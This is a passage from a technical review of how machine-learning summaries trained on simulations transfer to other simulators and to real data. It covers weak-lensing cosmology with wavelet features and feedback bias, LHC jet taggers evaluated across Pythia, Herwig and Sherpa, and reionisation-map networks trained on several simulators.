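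Some methods train the filters while restricting their form. Pedersen, Eickenberg and Ho (2022), in *Learnable wavelet neural networks for cosmological inference*, let training adjust four properties of each wavelet, including its width and direction. Trained on 1,000 IllustrisTNG maps, their network estimated σ8 with an error of 4.3 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. With 10,000 maps the gap narrowed, with errors of 3.4 and 4.0 per cent. Craigie and colleagues trained smooth filters on 400 simulated universes and raised the average posterior density at the true parameters by 16 per cent over fixed wavelets. They regard the fixed wavelets as the most robust of their three methods and the convolutional network as the least.

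In both studies the training and test maps came from the same simulation suite, so an advantage with few training maps is evidence against overfitting but not against shortcuts.

### How gas and black holes bias fixed features

The value of a fixed feature still changes when the physics does, even though its formula stays the same. Marinichenko, van Daalen and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMINGO*, measured this effect for the scattering transform. Using a suite of large simulations, they divided each coefficient from a simulation with gas, stars and black holes by the same coefficient from a matching dark-matter-only simulation. Feedback lowered the coefficients by up to 10 per cent. The ratio depended strongly on the feedback model but hardly at all on the cosmology, so a single correction could work for many cosmologies if astronomers knew how strong feedback is.

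When Marinichenko and colleagues added noise from galaxy shapes, the reduction fell to about 1 per cent. Feedback can still cause a large bias if this change is large relative to the survey's error bars, as it would be for a survey that measures the coefficient to 0.2 per cent.

Tersenov and colleagues followed the effect through to the inferred parameters. Their maps came from CosmoGrid, a suite that covers 2,500 cosmologies and provides each map in two versions. One version has gravity only. In the other, a correction model redistributes the mass inside halos to imitate the effects of stars and black holes. They trained a normalising flow on the gravity-only maps, then gave it both versions of maps with the same cosmology. To measure the bias, they compared the means of the two posteriors, θ₁ and θ₂, using

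Q = (θ₁ − θ₂) C⁻¹ (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ,

where C is the covariance expected for the difference. They converted Q to an equivalent number of standard deviations, σ. The comparison covers Ωm, σ8 and w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density.

| Statistic | Bias at 2,000 square degrees | Bias at 14,000 square degrees | Bias above 30,000 square degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 0.4σ | 2.2σ | About 3.5σ |
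| Starlet peak counts | 0.8σ | 3.6σ | Over 6σ |
| Starlet ℓ1-norm | 1.0σ | 3.6σ | Over 6σ |

The middle area is similar to what the Euclid mission and the Rubin Observatory will cover. Feedback shifts the estimates by about the same amount whatever the area, but the error bars shrink roughly as the square root of the area, so a bias that is negligible in a small survey becomes serious in a large one. At 14,000 square degrees, the power spectrum gave a bias of 2.2σ even though feedback changed the spectrum by only about 1.5 per cent at the finest scales.

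The wavelet statistics were more biased at every area, partly because their error bars are smaller and partly because their estimates shifted in a different direction. Lensing constrains a combination of Ωm and σ8 much better than either one separately. The power spectrum's estimate moved along the poorly constrained direction, towards lower Ωm, while the wavelet estimates moved towards lower σ8 and lower w, with little change in Ωm. So a statistic that captures more information about cosmology can be more sensitive to errors in the simulator, whether or not any part of it is trained.

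Tersenov and colleagues did not include a trained encoder in their feedback tests. Feedback biased the trained networks of Lahiry and colleagues in the same direction as the ℓ1-norm, but the two studies' maps and error bars differ too much to show which method is more biased.

### Scale cuts

A scale cut removes the scales on which researchers do not trust the simulator. Smoothing a map before training a network serves the same purpose, but when researchers use the power spectrum or the starlet bands, they can simply leave out the numbers that describe the finest structure.

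Tersenov and colleagues removed small scales from each statistic until the bias fell to 0.3σ or less. For the power spectrum, they set a maximum multipole ℓ, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 180/ℓ degrees. The full maps reached ℓ = 1,024, but the maximum fell to 860 for a survey of 2,000 square degrees, 460 for one of 14,000, and 340 for the full sky. For both wavelet statistics, removing the finest of the four bands was enough at every survey area, although the remaining bias for the full sky was at the threshold.

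This result required discarding a lot of the data in the wavelet statistics, so it is weak evidence that they are more robust on the remaining scales. The three remaining bands mostly contain multipoles below about 336, almost exactly the range kept for the power spectrum at full sky. Because each band covers a factor of two in size, an analysis of a smaller survey cannot remove just part of one, and probably discards more data than it needs to.

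The figure of merit, which is the inverse of the posterior volume for the three parameters, shows how much information survives:

| Figure of merit after scale cuts, in units of 10,000 | 2,000 square degrees | 14,000 square degrees | Full sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 2.3 | 14.5 | 54.9 |
| Starlet peak counts | 1.1 | 15.5 | 64.0 |
| Starlet ℓ1-norm | 2.7 | 26.1 | 143.4 |

The ℓ1-norm was among the most biased statistics before the cuts but retained the most information after them. At 14,000 square degrees, its advantage was a factor of 1.8, but its figure of merit varied by about 30 per cent between training runs. The full-sky comparison, which gives a factor of 2.6, is steadier and fairer because both statistics keep about the same range of scales there.

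The exact cuts apply to one model of feedback at one strength, and stronger feedback could require stricter cuts. Feedback mainly reduces the number of very bright pixels, so dropping only the brightest bins of the ℓ1-norm and keeping the rest of the band might preserve more information. Tersenov and colleagues left this for later work.

### A trained network on the same maps

*Can we trust higher-order weak lensing?* (Tersenov, 2026), a talk at a conference in Heraklion in June 2026, directly compared a trained network with the ℓ1-norm. Both methods used the same set of about 324,000 square patches of simulated sky, each 10 degrees on a side, from 899 cosmologies. The convolutional network, trained to maximise mutual information, compressed each patch to a short summary. The network's summaries and the ℓ1-norms went to the same kind of normalising flow.

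The network reached a figure of merit of 3,326 and the ℓ1-norm 3,045. The network's advantage is about 9 per cent by these numbers, although Tersenov reports about 7 per cent. Both passed coverage tests and rank-based calibration checks reasonably well.

A researcher had to choose how to combine the distance bins for the ℓ1-norm, whereas the network could combine them on its own. Besides the map for each bin, Tersenov included maps made by multiplying pairs of bins, which raised the ℓ1-norm's figure of merit by about 20 per cent. Without these products, the network's lead would have been about 30 per cent.

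### False precision

Tersenov warns that the network could also use information that no real survey provides. The examples in the talk are the geometry of the patches, distortions from flattening a curved sky when patches are 20 degrees wide, and the average of each map. The typical size of the average in a simulated patch depends on Ωm and σ8, so a network can use the average to narrow the posterior. A survey cannot measure this average, so the extra precision is false.

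Calibration checks largely miss this problem, according to Tersenov, because the test maps come from the same simulator and contain the same artificial cue. Suppose that x2 in the two-number example is such a cue and that a survey can measure only x1. On simulated data, the summary of both numbers gives a standard deviation of 0.1, which passes coverage tests, but a real survey could achieve 1 at best. Posterior volume does not reveal the problem either, since it improves as the false precision grows.

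Fixed features can also exploit shortcuts. If Tersenov had multiplied the maps over the whole sphere before cutting out patches, the products would have appeared to improve the ℓ1-norm's figure of merit about fourfold. About 92 per cent of that gain would have been leakage from outside the patch, because each pixel of such a product depends on the whole sky. But a fixed feature can use such a cue only if its formula responds to it, which a researcher can check, whereas training rewards a network for using any cue that narrows the posterior.

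The remedy is to remove from the simulated maps whatever a survey cannot measure, so Tersenov and colleagues subtracted the average of κ inside the survey area. This remedy works only for cues that someone has thought of. Tersenov and colleagues do not report how much false precision the network gains from each cue, so it is unclear how that compares with the network's advantage of 7 to 9 per cent.

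### Remixing the maps

The network had a much larger advantage when Tersenov changed how the maps divided up the matter. The Bernardeau–Nishimichi–Taruya (BNT) transform replaces the map for each distance bin with a weighted combination of maps,

κ′ᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ κⱼ,

with weights chosen so that nearby matter cancels in all but the first map. Feedback has its largest effect on the angular scales of interest in nearby matter, so this confines most of the contamination to one map. For the power spectrum, Tersenov and colleagues could then cut fine scales from the first map alone. At 14,000 square degrees, this kept 92 of 120 numbers instead of 50, and raised the figure of merit by a factor of about 1.4.

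For the wavelet statistics, the transform greatly widened the posteriors. Two maps are enough to see why. Suppose that

A = c + noise and B = c + d + noise,

where c is structure from nearby matter and d is the extra structure in front of the more distant galaxies. The two noises are independent and equally strong. Then B − A contains d but not c, and its noise is √2 times as strong. This noise also has a correlation of −0.71 with the noise in A. No information has disappeared, since adding A to B − A gives B again. But the ℓ1-norm makes a separate histogram of each map, so it sees a weak signal under strong noise and misses how the maps vary together.

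In the talk, the ℓ1-norm's figure of merit fell from 3,045 to 779, or 0.26 times its original value, even with the products of pairs. The network's fell only from 3,326 to 3,186, or 0.96 times its original value. When Tersenov used a different fixed combination of the maps that removed the correlations in the noise, the ℓ1-norm's figure of merit recovered to 1.06 times its original value, which confirms that the information was still in the maps. In *Unlocking Non-Gaussian Information in Weak Lensing*, Tersenov, Lanusse and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the apparent loss to an incomplete treatment of correlations between maps.

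This result would bear on transfer only if the network had kept the weights it learned on ordinary maps. Tersenov does not say which maps the network was trained on, but explains that its first layer combines the maps and can reverse the transform. Training on ordinary maps would not have taught the network that reversal, so Tersenov almost certainly retrained it on the remixed ones. The comparison therefore shows that a network can adapt to rearranged data when trained on it. A network that kept its original weights might well have failed, because the remixed maps have much weaker signals and correlated noise.

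The ℓ1-norm's posteriors remained calibrated after the remixing, so the drop to 0.26 was a loss of information, not a bias. Fixed features can lose information too, if their formula does not suit the data.

### Training a network to add to a fixed feature

The Dark Energy Survey team combined the two approaches in its 2026 analysis of real lensing maps. The researchers first compressed the power spectrum to ten numbers, J, and froze that compression. They then trained a convolutional network F on one part of the sky to maximise

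I(θ; F | J),

the information that F adds about the parameters once J is known. They did the same for two more parts of the sky, each time freezing the earlier networks. The resulting figure of merit for Ωm, w and a combination of σ8 and Ωm was almost three times that of earlier analyses of the same data with two-point statistics, the family that includes the power spectrum.

This design prevents the network from leaving out the power spectrum in the early steps, but the last step weakens this protection. The team repeated the procedure four times and trained another network to compress the 88 resulting numbers to seven. Training on the source leads that network to mix the power spectrum with other cues in whatever proportion works best there, as the encoder in the two-number example mixes x1 with x2.

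### The Dark Energy Survey check

Another paper in the series, also titled *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, tests a trained network on mock data from a different simulator. The survey team trained the network on more than a million mock surveys made from CosmoGrid, with maps of lensing and galaxy positions. The strength of feedback varied between the training maps, a form of domain randomisation. The network produced 20 numbers, and a normalising flow learned their likelihood.

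The test data were 15 mock surveys from Buzzard, a set of simulated galaxy catalogues. Buzzard uses a different gravity code with finer settings, and it places galaxies according to the halos around them, whereas the training maps assume that galaxy density is proportional to matter density. The team did not retrain the network or refit its read-out on these mocks.

To make a small bias visible, the researchers multiplied the likelihoods of the 15 mocks, which should shrink the error bars by a factor of about √15, or 3.9. The most probable parameter values were within 0.5σ of the truth, where σ is the uncertainty from a single mock survey. This held for lensing alone, galaxy positions alone and both together. A bias just under 0.5σ would be nearly two standard deviations in the combined result, so the test rules out large errors but not moderate ones, which would matter more in a larger survey.

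The network passed after the team removed fine structure from the maps. The team blurred the lensing maps over 8 Mpc/h and the galaxy maps over 32 Mpc/h, then added random noise to hide the remaining fine structure, which a network might otherwise amplify. Even with these cuts, the network's figure of merit for the two main lensing parameters was two to three times that of the power spectrum.

The researchers also changed one feature of the CosmoGrid simulations at a time. One test used about 15 times as many particles, which checks for the kind of failure that Bayer and colleagues found when they changed the resolution of their gravity simulations. Another left out feedback. Every change shifted the estimates by less than 0.3σ.

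The Buzzard mocks are not a fully independent check, because the team also used them, along with other tests, to choose the amount of blurring. It also adjusted the clustering of the lensed galaxies in the training maps to match a Buzzard simulation, as it would with real data. All the Buzzard mocks have the same cosmology and none includes feedback, so they do not test the network on an unfamiliar model of gas. The power spectrum met the same criteria, so the check does not show whether the trained summary is more fragile than a fixed one.

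## Particle-jet classifiers trained on one event generator

Particle physicists, like cosmologists, train networks on simulations, but they can also test them on real data for which they largely know the right answer. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, each quark or gluon that flies out turns into a narrow spray of particles, called a jet, before it reaches a detector. A jet classifier, or tagger, takes the particles in a jet and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a certain kind of particle is to have started it. The score is a one-number summary, and the type of jet takes the place of cosmological parameters such as Ωm and σ8.

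A top quark decays into three quarks, and if it moves fast enough, all three end up in one jet with three dense cores, or prongs. Top tagging separates these jets from the far more common jets that light quarks and gluons produce. Quark–gluon tagging is harder because quark jets and gluon jets both have a single prong. Gluons radiate more than quarks, so their jets are wider and contain more particles.

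### Why Pythia and Herwig disagree

Physicists call their simulators event generators. A generator first calculates the initial collision from theory. It then simulates a shower, in which the outgoing quarks and gluons radiate more gluons. Finally, it simulates hadronisation, in which the quarks and gluons combine into particles that a detector can record. Theory allows more than one way to model the shower and hadronisation. Pythia orders the emissions in the shower by their sideways momentum, and its hadronisation model treats the field between two quarks as a string that stretches and breaks into particles. Herwig orders emissions by angle and groups the quarks into clusters, which then decay.

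*Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) examines where the differences arise. Chattopadhyay passed the same initial collisions through both generators and trained a network to distinguish the results using eight jet quantities. After the shower alone, the number of particles in a jet accounted for most of the difference. With hadronisation added, the jet's mass and shape mattered more. In the full simulation, which also includes weaker collisions between other parts of the protons, both shape and particle number contributed.

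### Individual particles and hand-designed quantities

The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, trained six top taggers on about 9 million jets simulated with Pythia and a detailed model of its detector. One tagger received 15 hand-designed quantities, fixed features in the sense used for cosmological maps. The others received the individual particles. The table gives the background rejection, the number of background jets for each one that passes the tagger, at a threshold set to pass a fixed share of top jets.

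| Tagger | Input | Rejection with 50% of top jets passing | Rejection with 80% passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | Image made from the particles | 18 | 4.6 |
| Energy flow network | Particles, weighted by momentum | 24 | 5.7 |
| Dense network | 15 hand-designed quantities | 47 | 10.4 |
| Dense network | List of particles | 73 | 12.5 |
| Particle flow network | Set of particles | 93 | 14.6 |
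| ParticleNet | Particles and their neighbours | 156 | 20.6 |

The researchers then kept the trained taggers fixed and changed the simulation. For top jets, they replaced Pythia's shower and hadronisation models with Herwig's, found the new threshold that half the top jets passed, and recalculated the background rejection. For background jets, they compared two shower models within Herwig and two hadronisation models within Sherpa, a third generator. The choice of shower and hadronisation models caused more uncertainty than errors in the detector model did.

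Among the taggers that received particles, the more accurate ones generally depended more on the generator. ParticleNet was much more sensitive to the generator than the energy flow network, whose design limits the influence of low-momentum particles. The image network was an exception, with poor accuracy and large uncertainty.

Some of this pattern may come from how the study measured uncertainty. When the share of top jets that pass rises from 50 to 80 per cent, rejection falls by a factor of 7.6 for ParticleNet and 4.1 for the energy flow network. The same shift in the scores of top jets therefore changes ParticleNet's rejection more, even if both networks rely on equally trustworthy cues.

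Jet classifiers can depend strongly on the event generator even when their inputs are hand-designed quantities. In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021), Ghosh and Nachman trained a network on seven such quantities to recognise jets from W bosons, and its background rejection differed by about 40 per cent between Pythia and Herwig. The contrast drawn in *Lund Plane to Bloch (LP2B) Encoding for Object and Polarization Tagging* (2026) is therefore too strong as a general rule. That paper puts the uncertainty from showers and hadronisation as high as 40 per cent for image and graph networks in top tagging, and describes taggers that use hand-designed quantities as largely unaffected.

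### Harder jets and lost information

A tagger trained on Pythia can do worse on Herwig because it learned the wrong cues, or because Herwig's jets are harder for any tagger to tell apart. In *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022) made it possible to separate these causes by training the same network on each of three generators and testing each trained version on all three. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random quark jet gets a higher score than a random gluon jet, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

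| AUC | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Tested on Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Tested on Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The AUC of the network trained on Pythia is 0.096 lower on Herwig jets than on Pythia jets. A network trained on Herwig reaches only 0.833 on Herwig jets, so 0.067 of the drop comes from Herwig jets being harder to classify and 0.029 from training on the wrong generator. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them can't recover the 0.029, which counts as lost information in the terms used for cosmological summaries.

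Butter and colleagues traced most of the difference between the generators to the number of particles in gluon jets. Quark jets have similar numbers in all three generators, but Herwig's gluon jets typically have about 40 particles and Pythia's 45 to 50, so Herwig's gluon jets look more like quark jets. Particle number is an imperfect example of a shortcut because it is useful in every generator, though to different degrees. The network trained on Herwig classifies Herwig jets better than the Pythia-trained network does, so a different weighting of the cues would work better there, but the experiment does not identify which cue the Pythia-trained network underused.

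### Training on a blend

Butter and colleagues also trained taggers on blends of Pythia and Herwig and used Sherpa as a stand-in for real data. In one version, they simply mixed the jets, with a fraction r from Pythia. In the other, they trained a network to tell the two generators apart and used it to give each Herwig jet x the weight

w(x) = [p_Pythia(x) / p_Herwig(x)]^r,

where p is the probability density of such a jet in each generator. Setting r to 0 leaves the Herwig sample unchanged, and setting it to 1 makes the sample imitate Pythia. The tagger also received r as an input, so a single training run covered every blend.

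The two versions gave consistent results, with accuracy changing smoothly between the extremes. Going from pure Pythia to pure Herwig raised AUC by 0.029 on Herwig and lowered it by 0.014 on Pythia. On Sherpa, no blend was more accurate than pure Pythia, which was nearly as accurate as a network trained on Sherpa. But the Pythia tagger was overconfident on Sherpa, whereas the Herwig tagger was well calibrated. The researchers could therefore tune the blend on calibration data and vary it to estimate uncertainty, but no blend gave both the best accuracy and the best calibration. Training on several simulators has worked better in other fields, such as the study of cosmic reionisation maps.

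### Measuring resilience

Physicists call a tagger resilient if its performance changes little between simulators. *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021) calculates resilience from the shares of quark and gluon jets that pass a threshold in a reference sample and an alternative one. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, measured it as the percentage change in AUC when a tagger trained on Pythia is tested on Herwig. They compared many architectures on both tagging tasks and found that more complex networks had a higher AUC but were less resilient. Simple particle counts did well in quark–gluon tagging for their level of resilience.

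Napolitano, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A compact, interrogable Tree Tensor Network Jet Tagger on Lund declustering trees* that this measure does not separate poor transfer from jets that are harder to classify. The network of Butter and colleagues would show a change of about 11 per cent, of which 7 points come from Herwig's jets being harder. A powerful tagger may also lose more because it used information that Herwig's jets do not contain. For the quantum machine-learning model in the *Lund Plane to Bloch* paper, almost the entire drop came from the harder jets. The model was trained on Pythia and reached an AUC of 0.609 on Herwig, nearly the same as a version trained on Herwig. But that score is low, so the model had little generator-specific information to lose.

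Network size alone does not seem to determine resilience. Napolitano and colleagues built a tagger with 4,014 trainable parameters that follows the branching history of each jet, and compared it with a graph network that uses the same history but has about 391,000 parameters. The small tagger was nearly as accurate on Pythia, and its performance changed by a similar amount on Herwig. The choice of input may therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

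Gambhir and colleagues also showed how low resilience can bias a measurement. They used two networks trained on Pythia to estimate the fraction of quark jets in mixed samples from Herwig. They then tried to correct the estimates by reweighting one generator's jets to match the other's.

| Network | True quark fraction | Estimate on Herwig | Estimate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, less resilient | 0.50 | 0.296 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
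| Large, less resilient | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small, more resilient | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| Small, more resilient | 0.25 | 0.157 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Both networks were badly biased before the correction. Gambhir and colleagues conclude that only the small one was unbiased afterwards, but its error bars are two to three times wider, which makes it easier to count as unbiased. At a true fraction of 0.50, the two corrected estimates miss by similar amounts, 0.029 and 0.022. The small network's advantage is clearer at 0.25, where it misses by 0.018 and the large one by 0.055.

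### When two generators agree

Physicists often take the difference between Pythia and Herwig as the uncertainty from modelling jets. Training a tagger to behave the same way on both would reduce this estimate. Ghosh and Nachman tested this approach by training their W tagger with the same kind of penalty that Jo and colleagues applied to galaxy formation suites, so that a jet's generator could not be inferred from its score.

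The penalty cut the difference in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent, but made the tagger less accurate. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa hardly changed. A physicist who had only Pythia and Herwig would have halved the stated uncertainty without a matching improvement on Sherpa.

Suppose a tagger's score is a·u + b·v, where u and v are two properties of a jet. The average of u differs by 1 between the generators Pythia and Herwig. The average of v is the same in both, but 2 higher in real jets. The average score therefore differs by a between the generators, and their shared error in v shifts it by 2b. A training penalty on the difference between the generators pushes a, and with it the apparent uncertainty, towards zero. The error of 2b remains, and it grows if training raises b to make up for the loss of u.

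Two generators can share an approximation, and real jets need not lie between them. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger*, notes that earlier measurements of a quantity related to particle number differed from various generators' predictions by more than 50 per cent. Adding a third generator to the penalty would help only with the errors it reveals. In quark–gluon tagging, a penalty would also reduce accuracy, because particle number is both the best cue and the main difference between Pythia and Herwig. Butter and colleagues expect that a tagger would be useless without particle number.

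*Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, a 2026 paper on collider inference, concludes that hiding the simulation conditions from a network's internal features does not reliably reduce the bias in its results.

### Correction with control samples

Real collisions offer a more direct check. Top quarks usually come in pairs, and sometimes one of them decays into a muon, a neutrino and a jet from a bottom quark. Physicists can recognise that decay without looking at the other side of the collision, where a large jet is then likely to contain the second top quark. They use many such jets as a control sample, subtract or fit the remaining background, and measure the share that passes the tagger. The ratio

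scale factor = share passing in data / share passing in simulation

then corrects the simulation in later analyses. For the ATLAS tagger with 15 hand-designed quantities, the scale factor was below 1 at every jet momentum, according to Greif (2026), in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*. Even this tagger accepted fewer real top jets than Pythia predicted.

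No one can pick out pure samples of quark and gluon jets in this way, so the 2025 ATLAS study used two mixtures. Of the two main jets in a collision, the one closer to the beam is more often a quark jet. If q and g are the distributions of scores for quark and gluon jets, the forward and central samples have the distributions

F = f₁q + (1 − f₁)g and C = f₂q + (1 − f₂)g,

where f₁ and f₂ are their quark fractions. One method takes the fractions from Pythia and solves for q and g. Another subtracts as much of C from F as possible without making any part negative, which isolates q if some range of scores contains only gluon jets. That condition usually failed, so the second method also needed a correction from simulation, though a smaller one.

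The scale factors ranged from 0.88 to 1.30 for quark jets, with uncertainties of 10 to 70 per cent. For the share of gluon jets rejected, they ranged from 0.61 to 1.05, with uncertainties of 10 to 95 per cent. Control samples reduce the dependence on generators but do not remove it. Differences between shower models were the largest source of uncertainty for central jets of moderate momentum. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) also includes the difference between Pythia and Herwig in its modelling uncertainties, which range from 0.5 to 14 per cent.

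A scale factor corrects a biased efficiency, much as refitting a read-out corrects a biased posterior, but it cannot make the tagger better at separating real jets. According to the 2024 ATLAS study, performance lost on real data therefore cannot be recovered.

Cosmologists can't make the same correction, because it requires real data for which they independently know the answer. Colliders produce many top quarks and other kinds of jet, and the rest of each collision helps physicists identify them. Every part of the sky has the same unknown Ωm and σ8, so observing more of it reduces the noise but doesn't provide a second universe with known parameters on which to check a summary. Cosmologists can still use unlabelled observations to adapt a network.

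Particle physicists face a similar problem when they search for jets with four or more prongs, which known particles rarely produce. *A method for correcting the substructure of multiprong jets* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) corrects simulations of such jets one prong at a time. The researchers took two-pronged W jets from real top-pair collisions and measured how often each prong emitted particles at a given angle and relative momentum. They divided these rates by the simulated ones to get a weight for each emission, then multiplied the weights to correct a whole simulated jet. The correction also made simulated top jets, which have three prongs, match real ones better in the properties that had been modelled worst. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) applies the method to Higgs bosons that decay into two W bosons.

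For jets with four and six prongs, the CMS researchers could test the method only by correcting Pythia to match Herwig. The corrected jets agreed with Herwig within the uncertainties, but the two generators had differed little to begin with. Before correction, 53 per cent of four-prong jets and 41 per cent of six-prong jets passed the chosen network threshold in both generators. The test shows that the method does little harm when the generators already agree, but it is weak evidence that the method would correct a large error in real jets.

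## Training on several simulators at once: maps of cosmic reionisation

A network trained on one simulator can rely on any quirk that never varies in its training data. If the data come from several simulators, a quirk of one is no longer reliable across all the data, so training favours cues that the simulators share. But when Butter and colleagues blended two jet generators, no blend was more accurate on a third generator than the better of the two alone. Solt, Pober and Bach (2026) tested the approach more systematically on simulated maps of the early universe in *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization*. They varied the number of training simulators while keeping the amount of training data fixed.

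### Domain randomisation in robotics

Training on several simulators is a form of domain randomisation, an idea from robotics. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 that engineers completely randomise every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomise the rest.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. The simulated images were unrealistic, with random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting, slightly different camera positions and up to ten other objects on the table. The researchers reasoned that if the training images varied enough, a real image would be one more variation. On 480 webcam images, the average error was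 about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used the networks' estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The method needed highly varied training images. With 10,000 images, accuracy on real images fell sharply when the training set had fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures. The training images also had to include other objects. Without them, the error on real scenes that contained other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

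Engineers usually chose the ranges by trial and error on the real robot. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, instead inferred a posterior over the simulator's settings from recordings of the real system. Controllers trained on settings drawn from that posterior were more robust than those trained on settings from a uniform range. Cosmologists now use domain randomisation too, as in the newest CAMELS simulations. But varying one simulator's settings cannot reveal an error in an equation that every version uses, which is a reason to train on several simulators.

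### Reionisation and the 21 cm signal

About 300 million years after the Big Bang, nearly all the hydrogen between galaxies was neutral, meaning that each atom had its electron. Light from the first galaxies then stripped the electrons away, starting in bubbles around the galaxies. The bubbles grew and merged until almost all the hydrogen was ionised, about 600 million years later. Astronomers call this process reionisation.

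Neutral hydrogen emits faint radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm, and ionised hydrogen does not, so ionised bubbles appear as holes in a map of this signal. The expansion of the universe stretches the waves on their way to Earth by a factor of 1 + z, where z is the redshift. A higher redshift means an earlier time, and reionisation took place between redshifts of roughly 15 and 6. A radio telescope can therefore map different stages of reionisation by observing at different wavelengths.

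Radio emission from the Milky Way is several orders of magnitude brighter than the 21 cm signal from reionisation. Berklas and Pober (2025), in *Exploring the Model Dependence of MCMC-Based 21 cm Power Spectrum Parameter Constraints*, note that no telescope had yet detected its power spectrum. Researchers therefore have no real maps on which to test a network. Instead, they train it on some simulators and test it on another, which stands in for the real universe.

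### How the simulators mark ionised bubbles

Following every photon through a large enough box would take too much computing, so training sets come from approximate simulators. One of the most widely used is 21cmFAST. It draws a large sphere around each point in the box and shrinks it in steps, checking at each step whether

ζ · f ≥ 1.

Here f is the fraction of the sphere's matter in halos large enough to form stars. The efficiency ζ describes how many ionising photons those halos release into the surrounding gas. The condition holds when the sphere contains enough photons to ionise all its hydrogen.

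When a sphere passes this check, some versions of 21cmFAST mark only its central cell as ionised (central-voxel flagging), while others mark every cell inside it (full-sphere flagging). With the same settings, full-sphere flagging produces larger, rounder bubbles and faster reionisation. One comparison with a more detailed simulation favoured full-sphere flagging and a later one favoured central-voxel flagging, so both are plausible.

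Another simulator, zreion, does not model galaxies at all. It assumes that denser regions ionise earlier, and calculates when each point ionises from a map of the matter density. To do this, it multiplies the density fluctuations at each wavenumber k by

b(k) = b₀ / (1 + k/k₀)^α,

where b₀ is fixed at 0.593, and k₀ and α control how strongly the formula suppresses fine detail. Every cell in zreion is either fully neutral or fully ionised, while cells in 21cmFAST can be partly ionised.

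### One, two or three training simulators

Solt and colleagues made four data sets, three with versions of 21cmFAST and one with zreion.

| Data set | Simulator | Cells marked as ionised | Ionising efficiency of galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-voxel | 21cmFAST | Centre of each sphere | Depends on halo mass |
| Full-sphere | 21cmFAST | Whole sphere | Depends on halo mass |
| Mass-independent | 21cmFAST | Centre of each sphere | Same for all halos |
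| Zreion | zreion | Calculated from matter density | Not modelled |

The networks had to estimate the duration of reionisation,

Δz = z₂₅ − z₇₅,

where z₂₅ and z₇₅ are the redshifts at which 25 and 75 per cent of the hydrogen had been ionised. Δz has the same definition in every simulator, so a change in the meaning of the parameter cannot explain a failure. The researchers also adjusted the simulators' settings so that the four ranges of Δz overlapped, and the networks rarely had to estimate a duration outside their training range.

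Each simulated history became a cube of 30 slices, each 256 by 256 pixels, running from redshift 14.7 to 6. The cubes contained no noise or emission from the Milky Way. Every history started from its own random density field, which prevented a network from memorising particular structures.

Solt and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on every combination of one, two or three data sets, then tested it on the data sets left out of training. Each training set contained 2,400 cubes, divided equally among its simulators, so a network trained on a mixture could not do better simply because it had more training data.

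| Training simulators | Cubes from each | Mean squared error on familiar simulators | Mean squared error on unseen simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,400 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Two | 1,200 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Three | 800 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A mean squared error of 0.32 means misjudging the duration by about 27 per cent, and 0.01 means misjudging it by about 4 per cent. The networks trained on one simulator averaged 0.01 on their own data set, so the larger errors elsewhere do not mean that the other maps contain too little information. No one refitted the read-outs on the unseen simulators, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.13 is bias that refitting would remove and how much is lost information.

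The error on simulators used in training tripled, though it remained small. One possible reason is that the networks stopped using cues that worked in only one simulator. Another is that they had only a third as many examples from each simulator. Training a network on 800 cubes from a single simulator would distinguish between these explanations.

### Similar simulators in the mixture

Solt and colleagues conclude that more diverse training data helps a network generalise. The average error supports this, but two of the four data sets are very similar. The central-voxel and full-sphere sets differ only in how they mark bubbles, and networks trained on either one do well on the other. When one of these is the test set, larger training mixtures are more likely to include the other. It is in a third of the single-simulator training sets, two thirds of the pairs, and always in the mixture of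 three.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that any mixture containing the twin has an error of 0.02, and that any other mixture does no better than the average single simulator that is not a twin. That average must be about 0.38 to match the observed average of 0.32 across all single simulators. Including the twin more often would then be enough to lower the average error to 0.26 with two training simulators and 0.20 with three. The observed errors were lower, at 0.17 and 0.13, so mixing probably has a further benefit, but the twins alone could explain more than half of the improvement from one simulator to three.

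The table is also harder to interpret because it compares mixtures with the average single simulator. On full-sphere data, the network trained only on central-voxel data had an error of 0.02, while the network trained on all three other data sets had an error of 0.06. Adding the other two simulators and cutting the central-voxel cubes to 800 together made the estimates worse.

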